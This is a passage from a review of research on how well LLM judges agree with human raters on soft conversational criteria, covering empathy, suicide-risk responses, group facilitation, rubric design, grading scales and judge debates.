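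The judges therefore prefer GPT-5.1 even when the turns are scrambled. This is a serious weakness in a judge of timing, because whether the assistant interrupted depends entirely on the order of the turns. In a scrambled version of the launch discussion, Ben might give the test date before Ana asks for it, and the assistant might ask Ben a question after he has answered it.

Despite this result, the judges may have noticed the scrambling and still thought Qwen's chats were worse. Qwen had the lowest human win rate of the possible opponents, and nobody collected human verdicts on the scrambled chats. GPT-5.2 had also preferred GPT-5.1's intact chats to Qwen's on every topic, so a penalty for scrambling would have shown up only if it was large enough to reverse a verdict. Comparing each scrambled chat with its own original would test sensitivity to order directly, because length and style would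 be identical.

*Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues) reports that judges can detect extreme topic drift but still prefer assistant-style messages to natural dialogue.

### Length per turn and length per answer

Models that wrote longer turns generally won more often under the judges. Samanta and colleagues found that a straight-line fit on length accounted for 51% to 94% of the variation in win rates (R²) across the three judges.

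In the published data, the R² between turn length and win rate was 0.94 with Llama as judge, 0.74 with GPT-5.2 and 0.51 with Gemini. For people it was 0.40, mostly because Qwen wrote the shortest turns and came last. Without GPT-5.1, R² is about 0.97 for Llama but drops to 0.26 for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemini. Length could therefore explain nearly all of Llama's ranking. Something else about GPT-5.1's writing seems to raise its win rate with GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and GPT-OSS had the lowest win rate with Gemini despite writing the third-longest turns. These figures are rough because they cover only six models, but Soumik also found the strongest preference for padded answers in Llama 3.3 70B.

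This seems to contradict Norman and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench. There are doubts about how they calculated it, but the two studies also measured different things. Norman and colleagues used individual verdicts, in which many other differences between two answers obscure the effect of length. Samanta and colleagues used averages for six models, which smooth out those differences, so the same underlying preference produces a stronger correlation. Averages also mix the effect of length with the effects of other differences between models. A judge that gave little weight to length itself would still show a strong correlation if it scored a wordy model highly for other reasons.

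The tasks also differ, because a longer turn in a casual chat may sound like a speech. In one example, the judges preferred a long monologue to the short, interrupted exchange that people preferred.

A judge's preference for length is a bias only if it exceeds people's own. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-turn spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of +17.3% for LLM judges and +12.9% for people, so most of the judges' preference matched a human one. In the simulated chats, people's preference for longer turns almost disappears when Qwen is excluded (R² of about 0.08), so there was much less human preference for the judges to match.

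### Two studies with better agreement

Two later studies of group conversation report much higher agreement with people. In *MultiTalk* (September 2026), a speech model plays one named participant in a recording of a real meeting or other group conversation, lasting 32.6 minutes on average. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, reads the transcript with the speech model's lines inserted and assigns the participant one of four roles, such as facilitator or evaluator. It then scores 14 or 15 qualities from 1 to 5, using a written definition of each. One quality, group awareness, includes not strongly endorsing one person's controversial proposal in front of the others, so an assistant that recommended May would fail on that point.

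On 100 outputs from five models, Gemma's overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.898 with human scores, compared with 0.846 for a second judge, Qwen3.5-27B. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two raters rank the same items.

The outputs differed in obvious ways, which makes them easier to rank. Two of the five models scored less than 0.4 out of 100 on Chinese conversations, and any judge should rank such failures below a relevant contribution. The best model averaged only 13, while the real participants averaged 69. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would separate two competent assistants. The study doesn't report how well people agreed with one another.

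*MultiTalk* also doesn't test restraint. The judge sees what the model said but doesn't measure whether it interrupted, and a quality that doesn't apply counts as zero. A participant who rightly stays out of a disagreement could therefore lose points for not handling it. This may be one reason real participants averaged only 41 out of 100 for handling disagreement.

In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (November 2026), Jin, Yen and colleagues had four models write the next line in scenes from Chinese and English TV series, telling each model which character would speak. Three judges (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B) rated the lines from 1 to 5 on six criteria. For four of these, including naturalness and fit with the character's relationships, they judged the line against the scene so far. For the other two, they also read the scene's actual continuation and checked whether the new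 line fitted it.

The judges' average scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with human ratings (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.63). Three annotators gave 2,400 ratings in total, covering 12 lines for each of 200 scenes. Each line seems to have only one human rating, in which case agreement between annotators can't be measured.

Correlations and kappas are on different scales, but the results of all three studies can be used to estimate how often a judge and a person put two items in the same order. *MultiTalk* reports another rank correlation, Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the judge and the person put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The estimate for Jin and colleagues assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

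| Study | What people and judges graded | Standard | Reported agreement | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues | Two simulated chats | Personal preference | Kappa 0.11–0.18 | 58–62%, without human ties |
| Jin and colleagues | One line in a scene | Six criteria | Spearman 0.56 | About 70% |
| *MultiTalk* | One participant's part in a long conversation | 14 or 15 defined qualities | Spearman 0.85–0.90 | About 85–89% |

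A kappa of 0.18 and a correlation of 0.56 make the gap between 60% and 70% look much larger than it is. The choice of statistic also matters within a single study. Across the six models in the table of win rates, the judges' win rates correlate with people's at 0.54–0.70, which looks better than the kappas of 0.11–0.18. Without Qwen, the correlations fall to 0.23–0.47. As in *MultiTalk*, including something that everyone considers bad makes a judge look better.

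The rubric probably matters as well. To measure overall preference, Samanta and colleagues asked which group the rater would rather keep chatting with, which is a reasonable question for a person but gives a model no standard to apply except its own preferences. *MultiTalk* and *Know Your Role* instead define what to look for. In MSI-Bench, the judge checked one requirement at a time in scenes with several speakers and agreed with people at a kappa of 0.63, so group conversation alone doesn't prevent agreement. The choice of judge is less likely to be the main reason, because Llama 3.3 70B agreed least with people in Samanta's study and was also one of Jin's three judges. But the studies differ in task, rubric and range of quality, so they can't show how much each contributes.

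Judges whose scores correlate moderately with people's can still lead a developer to the wrong choice. Jin and colleagues tested whether models write better lines when the prompt gives the characters' relative rank. For GPT-5 mini on the Chinese scenes, adding rank lowered the judges' average score from 4.00 to 3.91 but raised people's from 3.07 to 3.46. The rise in people's scores wasn't statistically significant, but a developer who relied on the judges would have rejected a change that people may have liked.

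Jin's judges also graded only what a character said, because the script determined who spoke. In a separate test, the researchers had the models judge whether each character could plausibly speak next. On the English scenes, GPT-OSS 120B rated as plausible 99.7% of the characters who did speak next and 99.5% of those who didn't. Many of these answers are defensible, since several people could often plausibly speak next. But they give almost no information about whose turn it is, even though the same model was one of the three judges whose average ratings tracked people's moderately well.

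## Whose ratings a judge is checked against

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people do the rating, because different groups can rate the same message differently. Samanta and colleagues got ratings from graduate students who had taken no part in the chats, and the survey of perceived political slant got them from ordinary users. Other studies have used experts, crowdworkers (people paid small sums for short online tasks) or the people who were in the conversation.

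### Experts on empathy

Some of the best evidence that LLM judges can grade soft criteria comes from research on empathy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues tested judges on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support (*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026).

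The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own questions, for a total of 21 questions. Some are about what the supporter did, such as encouraging the other person to say more, and others are about how the reply would make that person feel. Three communication experts, crowdworkers and three models answered the questions. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received an explanation of empathic communication, three examples that experts had scored, and the conversation to be judged.

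The median weighted kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. Gemini agreed with the experts more than the crowdworkers did on 18 questions.

The 0.60 slightly flatters Gemini, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which contains less noise than one expert's. If any two experts correlate at $r = 0.58$, a fourth expert should correlate with the average of the three at about

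$$\frac{r\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{1+2r}} = \frac{0.58 \times 1.73}{1.47} \approx 0.68.$$

The formula is for correlations and averages, so it is only approximate for kappas and medians. It suggests that Gemini was somewhat less reliable than another expert would have been. The crowdworkers' ratings had the same advantage and still reached only 0.33.

The table shows some of the questions on which Gemini did best, and the four on which it did worst.

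| What the raters assessed | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.52–0.82 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.54–0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Empathy, in a single question | 0.51–0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fluency | 0.11–0.41 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
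| Relevance | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini did best on visible behaviours, such as the supporter asking a question or talking about themselves. Unsolicited advice matters most here because avoiding it is a form of restraint. Gemini's 0.66 on unsolicited advice is within the range of agreement between experts, so a judge can recognise when someone has said more than the situation called for, at least when the excess takes a familiar form. This doesn't show that a judge can tell when to say nothing, since every supporter was expected to reply.

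Gemini did worst at recognising when a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Experts marked the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. The crowdworkers were divided, and one thought it validated the person's feelings. The kappa of 0.17 covers only 50 conversations, so if few supporters were dismissive, a handful of verdicts could have changed it considerably.

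Across the 21 questions, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where they agreed more with one another (the two sets of kappas correlated at 0.67). Expert agreement is a useful first check on whether a criterion is clear enough to automate, though dismissiveness shows it isn't sufficient.

The three experts were also authors of the study, and one had trained with another, so they may share a view of empathy that other specialists don't. Gemini was given expert scores, while most crowdworkers had little or no training. Training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because in one dataset the crowdworkers had trained for up to an hour, and Gemini still agreed with the experts more than the crowdworkers did on two of the dataset's three questions.

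### Clinicians on suicide risk

VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the benchmark's judge with clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. Language models played users with ten profiles, and the chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

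Three of six licensed clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. For each dimension, they chose among best practice, suboptimal, potentially harmful and not relevant. Their form broke these ratings down into 30 items, which the judges also used.

Krippendorff's alpha between clinicians was 0.77. The four judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.77 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 0.78 (GPT-5.2), 0.81 (GPT-4o) and 0.82 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). This comparison again favors the judges, because a consensus is less noisy than a single rater. In a fairer test, Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the panel as one more rater. Alpha fell only from 0.77 to 0.76, so GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

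This result and those on empathy are the strongest case for using LLM judges on soft criteria. Neither task has an answer key, and both require sensitivity to what a distressed person needs. The judges came close to trained professionals on both, using rubrics that mostly describe recognisable behaviour.

The overall alpha hides some weak points, though, because it pools five dimensions with very different rates of harmful ratings. Clinicians gave a harmful rating 54% of the time on asking about risk but only 1.5% of the time on noticing it. A judge could beat chance on the pooled data just by giving more harmful ratings on the dimensions chatbots usually fail.

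The clinicians disagreed with one another most about guiding users to human help. GPT-4o's clearest weakness was in judging whether an AI respected its limits. It rated 3 of 90 conversations harmful (3%), while 37 of the clinicians' 270 ratings were "harmful" (14%). Most of the clinicians' harmful ratings here were for diagnosing the user with a specific condition, which GPT-4o gave as a reason only once. Diagnosing someone who hasn't asked for a diagnosis is a failure of restraint, and a judge may easily mistake it for helpfulness.

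Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement (alpha) of the judges but also missed the most harm. It caught 82 of the 106 harmful ratings in the clinicians' consensus, while GPT-5.2 caught 90. The difference is small, but a developer who chose by alpha alone would have picked the judge that was worse at detecting harm, which was the main task.

All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric, which may have raised their agreement. The authors also work for the company and own shares in it. Clinicians from outside the company might disagree more with one another and with the judge.

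### One judge, two panels

A judge can agree fairly well with one panel and not at all with another. SummEval, a collection that many studies reuse, contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems, each rated by three experts and, separately, by five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used these ratings to check one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, against each panel. The table shows the correlations.

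| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer with only the experts' ratings would conclude that the judge works moderately well, but one with only the crowdworkers' ratings would conclude it is useless.

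The usual suspicion is that the crowdworkers were careless, but careless raters wouldn't agree with one another. The reliability of a panel's average, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.83 for the crowdworkers and between 0.71 and 0.96 for the experts. Researchers sometimes correct for noise in human ratings by dividing a correlation by the square root of this reliability. For coherence, the correction hardly changes the judge's agreement with the crowdworkers:

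$$\frac{0.030}{\sqrt{0.829}} \approx 0.033.$$

Using a larger judge didn't improve agreement with the crowdworkers either. Narayanan tested six Qwen models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' own ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so closer agreement with the experts couldn't bring the judge closer to these crowdworkers.

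It is unclear what the crowdworkers were rating. The system that wrote the summary explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The source article explained 11–16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, but dividing 1,600 summaries into 100 groups at random would explain about 6%, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on remains unexplained. Narayanan also ruled out summary length and a shared impression of overall quality.

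An error in the data could produce the same pattern. If the crowdworkers' ratings were matched with the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, but their ratings would have no relation to the systems or to the experts' ratings. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement figures, but this kind of mix-up would not change those figures. There is no direct evidence that it happened. Either way, high reliability doesn't show that a panel measured the right thing.

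The experts' agreement also calls for some caution. Their alpha was 0.41 in the first round of rating, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 in a second round, in which they could see one another's scores. They may have corrected mistakes or merely moved their scores closer together.

Narayanan recommends checking whether a panel's ratings vary with whatever the developer wants to compare. A developer checking a panel for the launch assistant could include a version that interrupts constantly. If the raters scored it the same as the normal version, their agreement with one another would be no reason to trust them as a standard for interruptions. Passing this check wouldn't prove the panel is right, because raters could tell the versions apart by something irrelevant, such as message length.

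### Items with more than one right rating

Some disagreement comes from how researchers collect ratings. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) studied rating indeterminacy, in which more than one rating of an item can be correct. They distinguished forced choice, where each rater must pick one answer, from response sets, where raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

Forced choice can make a developer pick the worse judge. Suppose people rate 100 of the assistant's messages as "well timed" or "unneeded", and both ratings are reasonable for 20 of them. If they must choose one rating, people give the assistant the benefit of the doubt and call all 20 well timed. Judge C calls these 20 messages unneeded and matches people on the other 80. Judge D matches people on those 20 but gets 10 of the clear ones wrong. The developer would pick D because it agrees with people on 90 messages and C on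 only 80, even though all of C's ratings are reasonable.

With forced choice, judge D has higher agreement than judge C, 90% compared with 80%. With response sets, judge C scores 100% because all its verdicts are acceptable, while judge D still scores 90%. The ranking reverses because forced choice counts some of judge C's defensible verdicts as errors.

Response sets also have a weakness, because a rater who accepts every answer makes every judge look perfect. They work best if raters only occasionally accept more than one answer and the developer reports how often this happens.

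### Asking the people who were there

Experts and crowdworkers both rate conversations they did not take part in. In one of Kumar and colleagues' four datasets, the people who had shared a problem also rated how the reply made them feel, such as how understood or cared for they felt. Across six such questions, their ratings agreed with the crowdworkers' at a median kappa of 0.33, but at only 0.11 with the experts'.

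On the same six questions, Gemini's kappa was 0.45–0.63 with the experts and only 0.06–0.13 with the crowdworkers. Its agreement with the people who received the replies isn't reported, but it may well have been low, since Gemini's ratings resembled the experts'. So a judge can be almost as reliable as an expert and still predict poorly whether a reply comforted anyone.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both the recipients' and the crowdworkers' ratings, making the two groups look more similar than they were. Even if the recipients' ratings are accurate, they aren't the right standard for every purpose. A company training counsellors may want the experts' view of good technique, while one that offers companionship may care more about how its users feel.

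Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, compared judges with participants on a larger scale, using 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, most about half an hour long. After each conversation, the participants answered questions about how enjoyable and successful it had been, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

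Four small open models rated each conversation from its recording or transcript. The best rank correlation with the participants' scores was 0.32 from audio (Phi-4 Multimodal) and 0.28 from text (Qwen3.5 27B). When one of the 91 most successful conversations was paired with one of the 35 least successful, these two judges rated the more successful one higher about 90–94% of the time, but always picking the longer one would have been right 83% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, the judges were right 66% and 63% of the time, compared with 61% for length alone.

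Calibration puts the scores of different judges on the participants' scale. The recommended version uses 32 reference conversations with known participant scores. If $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ those of the judge's scores, a judge's score $c$ becomes

$$t(c) = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}(c - \mu_m).$$

This makes a score of 0.8 mean roughly the same for every judge, which is useful when researchers replace one model with another. But it doesn't change how a judge ranks the conversations, so a rank correlation of 0.32 stays the same.

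The calibrated scores are also poor predictions of what participants would report. Calibration gives the judge's scores the same mean (0.785) and standard deviation (0.094) as the participants' scores in the reference set, so a conversation that the judge puts one standard deviation above its own average gets 0.879. At a correlation of 0.32, the best prediction of the participants' score would be only $0.785 + 0.32 \times 0.094 \approx 0.815$. Most of the variation in the calibrated scores doesn't correspond to variation in the participants' scores.

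Züfle and colleagues also applied the calibration to 200 voice conversations about flight bookings, in which callers spoke to one of four AI systems or to a person. The judges' scores became much more similar in scale. But when other people compared the conversations in pairs, most of the judges matched them no better than a rule that always preferred the shorter conversation. On how well the agent had done the task, that rule agreed with them 65% of the time. Longer conversations were usually better between strangers but worse for bookings, so always preferring longer or shorter conversations would not suit both. The judges were small models, and larger ones may do better.

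### Liking a facilitator and benefiting from it

Participants can say whether an assistant bothered them, but they can't always tell whether it helped. Experiments with live groups show this because they measure both.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member was given facts that favoured Myloria, but the facts of all five together favoured Eldoron, so members had to share what they knew to find the best answer. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, which was given none of these facts and posted every 90 seconds.

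Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39% of the others. But only 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Participants rated the AI facilitator higher than an untrained human facilitator for drawing out information and summarising, but they also found it more distracting, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human's, and 68% of them addressed someone directly, compared with 25% of the human's. Some participants welcomed being addressed directly as a reminder to share more, while others felt singled out.

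*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* found a better result on a similar task, in which groups of three chose among job candidates. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator and in 32.6% of groups without one. Yet participants with and without a facilitator gave similar ratings to the discussion and to how demanding the task was.

Participants' liking for the facilitator didn't predict its benefit either. One version wrote to the whole group, and the other wrote to each member privately. Participants rated the public version higher on all eight questions about the facilitator, seven of them significantly, but 26 of 46 groups made the correct decision with each version.

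Some of the improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Unlike Alsobay's facilitator, this one spoke when it predicted a message would help, and it argued against early agreement. The groups were also smaller, and their members didn't all start with the same wrong favourite. These differences make it hard to say why one facilitator improved decisions and the other didn't.

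*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested facilitators on a task with no correct answer. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide a real donation budget among charities. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without them, but most participants preferred to have one.

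Many participants said they liked a facilitator because it included everyone. But people's turns were no more evenly distributed with a facilitator than without one, and groups wrote slightly fewer messages of their own (14 per discussion instead of 15). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase may be too strong, because a facilitator can make someone feel included by acknowledging their point, and turn counts don't measure that.

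The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 5.5 percentage points less with one type of facilitator and 3.8 points less with another. The researchers read the transcripts and found that facilitators often repeated a split that one member had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal seem like a natural starting point. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

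People don't always prefer a quiet facilitator. In the study that compared models, participants preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote about 540 and 580 words per discussion, Claude wrote about 230, and the three people together wrote only 100–120. Participants may also have liked other differences between the models. Still, a judge that favours a wordy facilitator doesn't necessarily disagree with the people in the group, although many participants also asked for fewer interruptions.

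### What a judge reading the transcript could have seen

A judge could have detected much of what these studies measured. For Alsobay and colleagues, GPT-4o read the messages and counted the facts. A judge, or an ordinary program, could also have counted how often each person spoke, how often the facilitator called on someone by name and how long its messages were.

The transcript alone is not enough to check the decision, but a judge given every member's facts could have worked out that Eldoron was the best choice. The facts mentioned in the discussion favoured Eldoron in 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator, but only 23% chose it. A judge that graded how well the group shared information would therefore have given high grades to many discussions that ended in the wrong decision.

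A judge could not have detected from any single transcript that the facilitators shifted money between charities. Repeating a member's proposal is a normal part of summarising, so a judge could correctly rate each summary neutral and grounded. The shift appears only when comparing averages across many groups with and without a facilitator. A developer therefore has to compare outcomes across groups to find out whether an assistant steers decisions.

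Participants' feelings are also often missing from the transcript. Suppose the assistant in the launch discussion writes, "Ben, we haven't heard from you about the tests," and Ben answers a minute later. He may have been glad of the chance to speak or embarrassed at being singled out, and his answer could be the same either way. A judge might guess from the wording how Ben felt, but finding out requires asking him.

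Liu and colleagues trained a facilitator that is one of the few cases where a judge's preferences can be compared with the experience of live participants. Their judge, which they had checked against outside annotators, preferred the trained facilitator to ones with hand-written instructions, in large part because it held back at the right moments. The researchers then used the trained facilitator in 462 live discussions and compared them with 432 earlier ones run by facilitators with hand-written instructions.

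The new facilitator sent 25% fewer messages. Participants reported less friction in the group (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. But they didn't rate the facilitator itself any better, and their rating of how productive it made the discussion was 0.30 points lower. Lower expectations may explain much of this gap, because the later participants were less enthusiastic about AI facilitators before they started. After Liu and colleagues subtracted each person's earlier expectations, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

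The judge's preference for restraint therefore matched a calmer discussion but not a better opinion of the facilitator. Liu and colleagues point out that their method evaluates each decision to speak or stay silent separately, so it doesn't account for how a long series of silences affects the participants. The group may come to feel that the facilitator isn't doing much, even if each silence was right on its own.

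## Attempts to make judges more reliable

When a judge disagrees with people, developers can rewrite its rubric, change its scale or add more judges. Researchers have tested each of these fixes, and several made judges more consistent without making them agree more with people.

### Splitting the rubric

A common way to make judges more reliable is to replace one overall grade with separate yes-or-no requirements, as MSI-Bench does. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports high agreement between a judge of this kind and people. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can find and fix the flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. Its 1,726 requirements come from the problems the projects' own experts raised when reviewing the proposals and the changes they agreed on. Two people checked 28 of the agents' reviews, making 852 yes-or-no decisions each, and agreed with each other at a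 kappa of 0.75. A single verdict from the judge agreed with a person's at an average kappa of 0.74.

These figures don't show that splitting helped, because there is no undivided rubric to compare them with. The task is also easier to judge than most soft criteria. Each requirement describes either a known flaw, such as a scheduling rule that lets two jobs block each other forever, or a change that fixes one. The judge mostly has to decide whether the agent's review includes it, which is close to grading with an answer key. Writing the requirements still took a lot of human work. Language models drafted 1,709 of them, and researchers then changed or removed 412.

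SLR-Eval penalizes an agent only for contradicting the experts. A suggestion that matches no requirement is not penalized, because it may be a good point that the experts missed. This rule suits a design review, but in a group chat it would let an agent send unneeded messages without penalty.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues compared grading separate qualities with giving one overall score in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). Their judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, graded student essays and answers to instructions. On an essay task with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o's overall scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.437 with people's scores. For separate qualities, such as organisation and word choice, the correlations were 0.36–0.50, and four of the five were higher than the overall score's. On a task with a simpler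 rubric, the overall score had the higher correlation, at 0.695 compared with 0.63–0.67 for separate qualities. Splitting the grade therefore seems to help most when an overall grade requires the judge to weigh many things at once.

Whether the judge checked the requirements separately mattered more. When GPT-4o checked each requirement of an instruction in its own call, its answers correlated with people's at 0.464. When it checked them all in one prompt, the correlation fell to 0.167 because it marked far too many requirements as met. Llama's correlation fell by almost the same amount. On the essays, the difference was smaller and sometimes favored the single prompt.

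Splitting a grade into separate requirements can also change what it measures. Three experts graded responses to instructions both with an overall score and with a yes or no on each requirement, and the two kinds of grades correlated at only 0.534. This may be partly because the share of yes answers gives every requirement equal weight, regardless of its importance.

### Rewriting the requirements that divide judges

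If several judges disagree about a requirement, its wording may be unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a developer can use such disagreements to repair a rubric without collecting human ratings. They split each rubric into requirements, identified those that five judges disagreed about most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other requirements, chosen at random.

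The repair increased agreement among the judges on one of three datasets, SummEval's summaries, where Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069 from 0.577. The control rewrites produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' agreement with experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007 in τ, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and on chats about a supplied text, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance.

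A clearer rule can make judges agree on the wrong verdict. Suppose five judges disagree about whether the assistant may post twelve seconds after Ana asks Ben a question. A rule that allows any message after ten seconds would make them agree that it may, even if Ana and Ben both found the message annoying.

Examples scored by people may help more because they show the judge what standard people apply. When Huynh and colleagues added three scored essays and some context to the separate requirements, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on every quality they tested, including from 0.452 to 0.554 on word choice. The same change did not consistently help Llama. It also did little for either judge on the answers to instructions, where the example answers had different requirements from the answers being graded.

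### Choosing a scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100, and 0.805 from 0 to 10. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure falls when one side always scores higher than the other.

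The 0–5 scale did best overall, but only narrowly, and 0–10 did best on the 25 items from MT-Bench. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the result doesn't show whether fewer options are better. The students changed scales along with the models, so some of the differences may come from the students.

The choice of judge and the type of task both affected agreement more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o alone and 0.596 for Mistral 7B. Agreement was 0.86–0.91 on toxicity, moral choices and the similarity of two sentences, but only 0.58 on summaries and 0.52 on MT-Bench's open-ended answers. A developer grading tact should expect agreement closer to the lower figures.

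*ResearchRubrics* (2025) found a larger gain from removing partial credit. When judges graded reports by AI research agents with a yes or no instead of three levels, their agreement with people rose from a macro-F1 of 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. Much of this gain could be due to chance, because two options are easier to match than three. If the options were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three and 0.50 with two, a difference almost as large as the gain.

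### Finding out what is wrong with a judge

When a judge gives unstable scores, the prompt may be at fault, or the judge may be unable to measure the quality at all. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with item response theory, a method from exam design that, given enough marks, can estimate both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty. The paper treats each response as a student and each wording of the judge's prompt as a question.

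They gave seven judges four versions of every prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The statistical model assumes that response $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$ that doesn't depend on the wording. The chance that wording $p$ leads to a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge gives a score of $k$ or more half the time, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the scores separate good responses from bad ones. If a typo shifts these values, the judge is sensitive to wording. If the hidden qualities remain uncertain regardless of the wording, the judge or its scale is too imprecise.

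Choi and colleagues set one threshold for precision and another for stability across wordings. All seven judges met the precision threshold when assessing whether a chat reply was grounded in a supplied text, but only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick also met the stability threshold. More detailed instructions made Maverick less stable and the other six judges more stable. For naturalness, coherence and engagingness, a five-point scale improved precision over a three-point scale, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

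These trials measured the judges' consistency, not their agreement with people. In a separate comparison with human ratings of groundedness, the estimated gap in quality between replies marked grounded and those marked ungrounded was about 2.4 times as wide for a judge as for people, even for GPT-4o, which had passed both checks. Some of this difference may be artificial, because a judge tends to repeat its verdict on four nearly identical prompts, which pushes the estimates apart. Developers can use the method to decide whether to work on the prompt or the scale, but someone still has to compare the repaired judge with people.

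### Debates between judges

In a debate, judges see one another's verdicts and reasons and can revise their own verdicts. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from SummEval. A strict judge and a lenient judge scored each text, then exchanged scores and reasons over four rounds. The final score was the average of their last scores. The table gives averages over six models, each of which played both judges. People gave the essays a mean score of 3.49 out of 5.

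| Method | Rank correlation with people, essays | Rank correlation with people, summaries | Mean essay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.504 | 0.458 | 3.35 |
| One strict judge | 0.499 | 0.447 | 2.73 |
| Debate between two neutral judges | 0.451 | 0.447 | 3.25 |
| Debate between a strict and a lenient judge | 0.424 | 0.409 | 2.90 |
| The same debate, with scores hidden | 0.399 | 0.368 | 2.77 |

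The single neutral judge agreed most closely with people on both tasks. Song and colleagues blame the strict–lenient debate's weaker results more on the strict role than on the debate, because the strict judge pulled the final score well below the midpoint of the two judges' separate scores. The table supports this explanation for the level of the scores, but less so for the ranking. A strict judge working alone ranked the essays almost as well as a neutral one, while a debate between two neutral judges worsened the ranking about two thirds as much as the strict–lenient debate did. On the summaries, the neutral debate did little harm.

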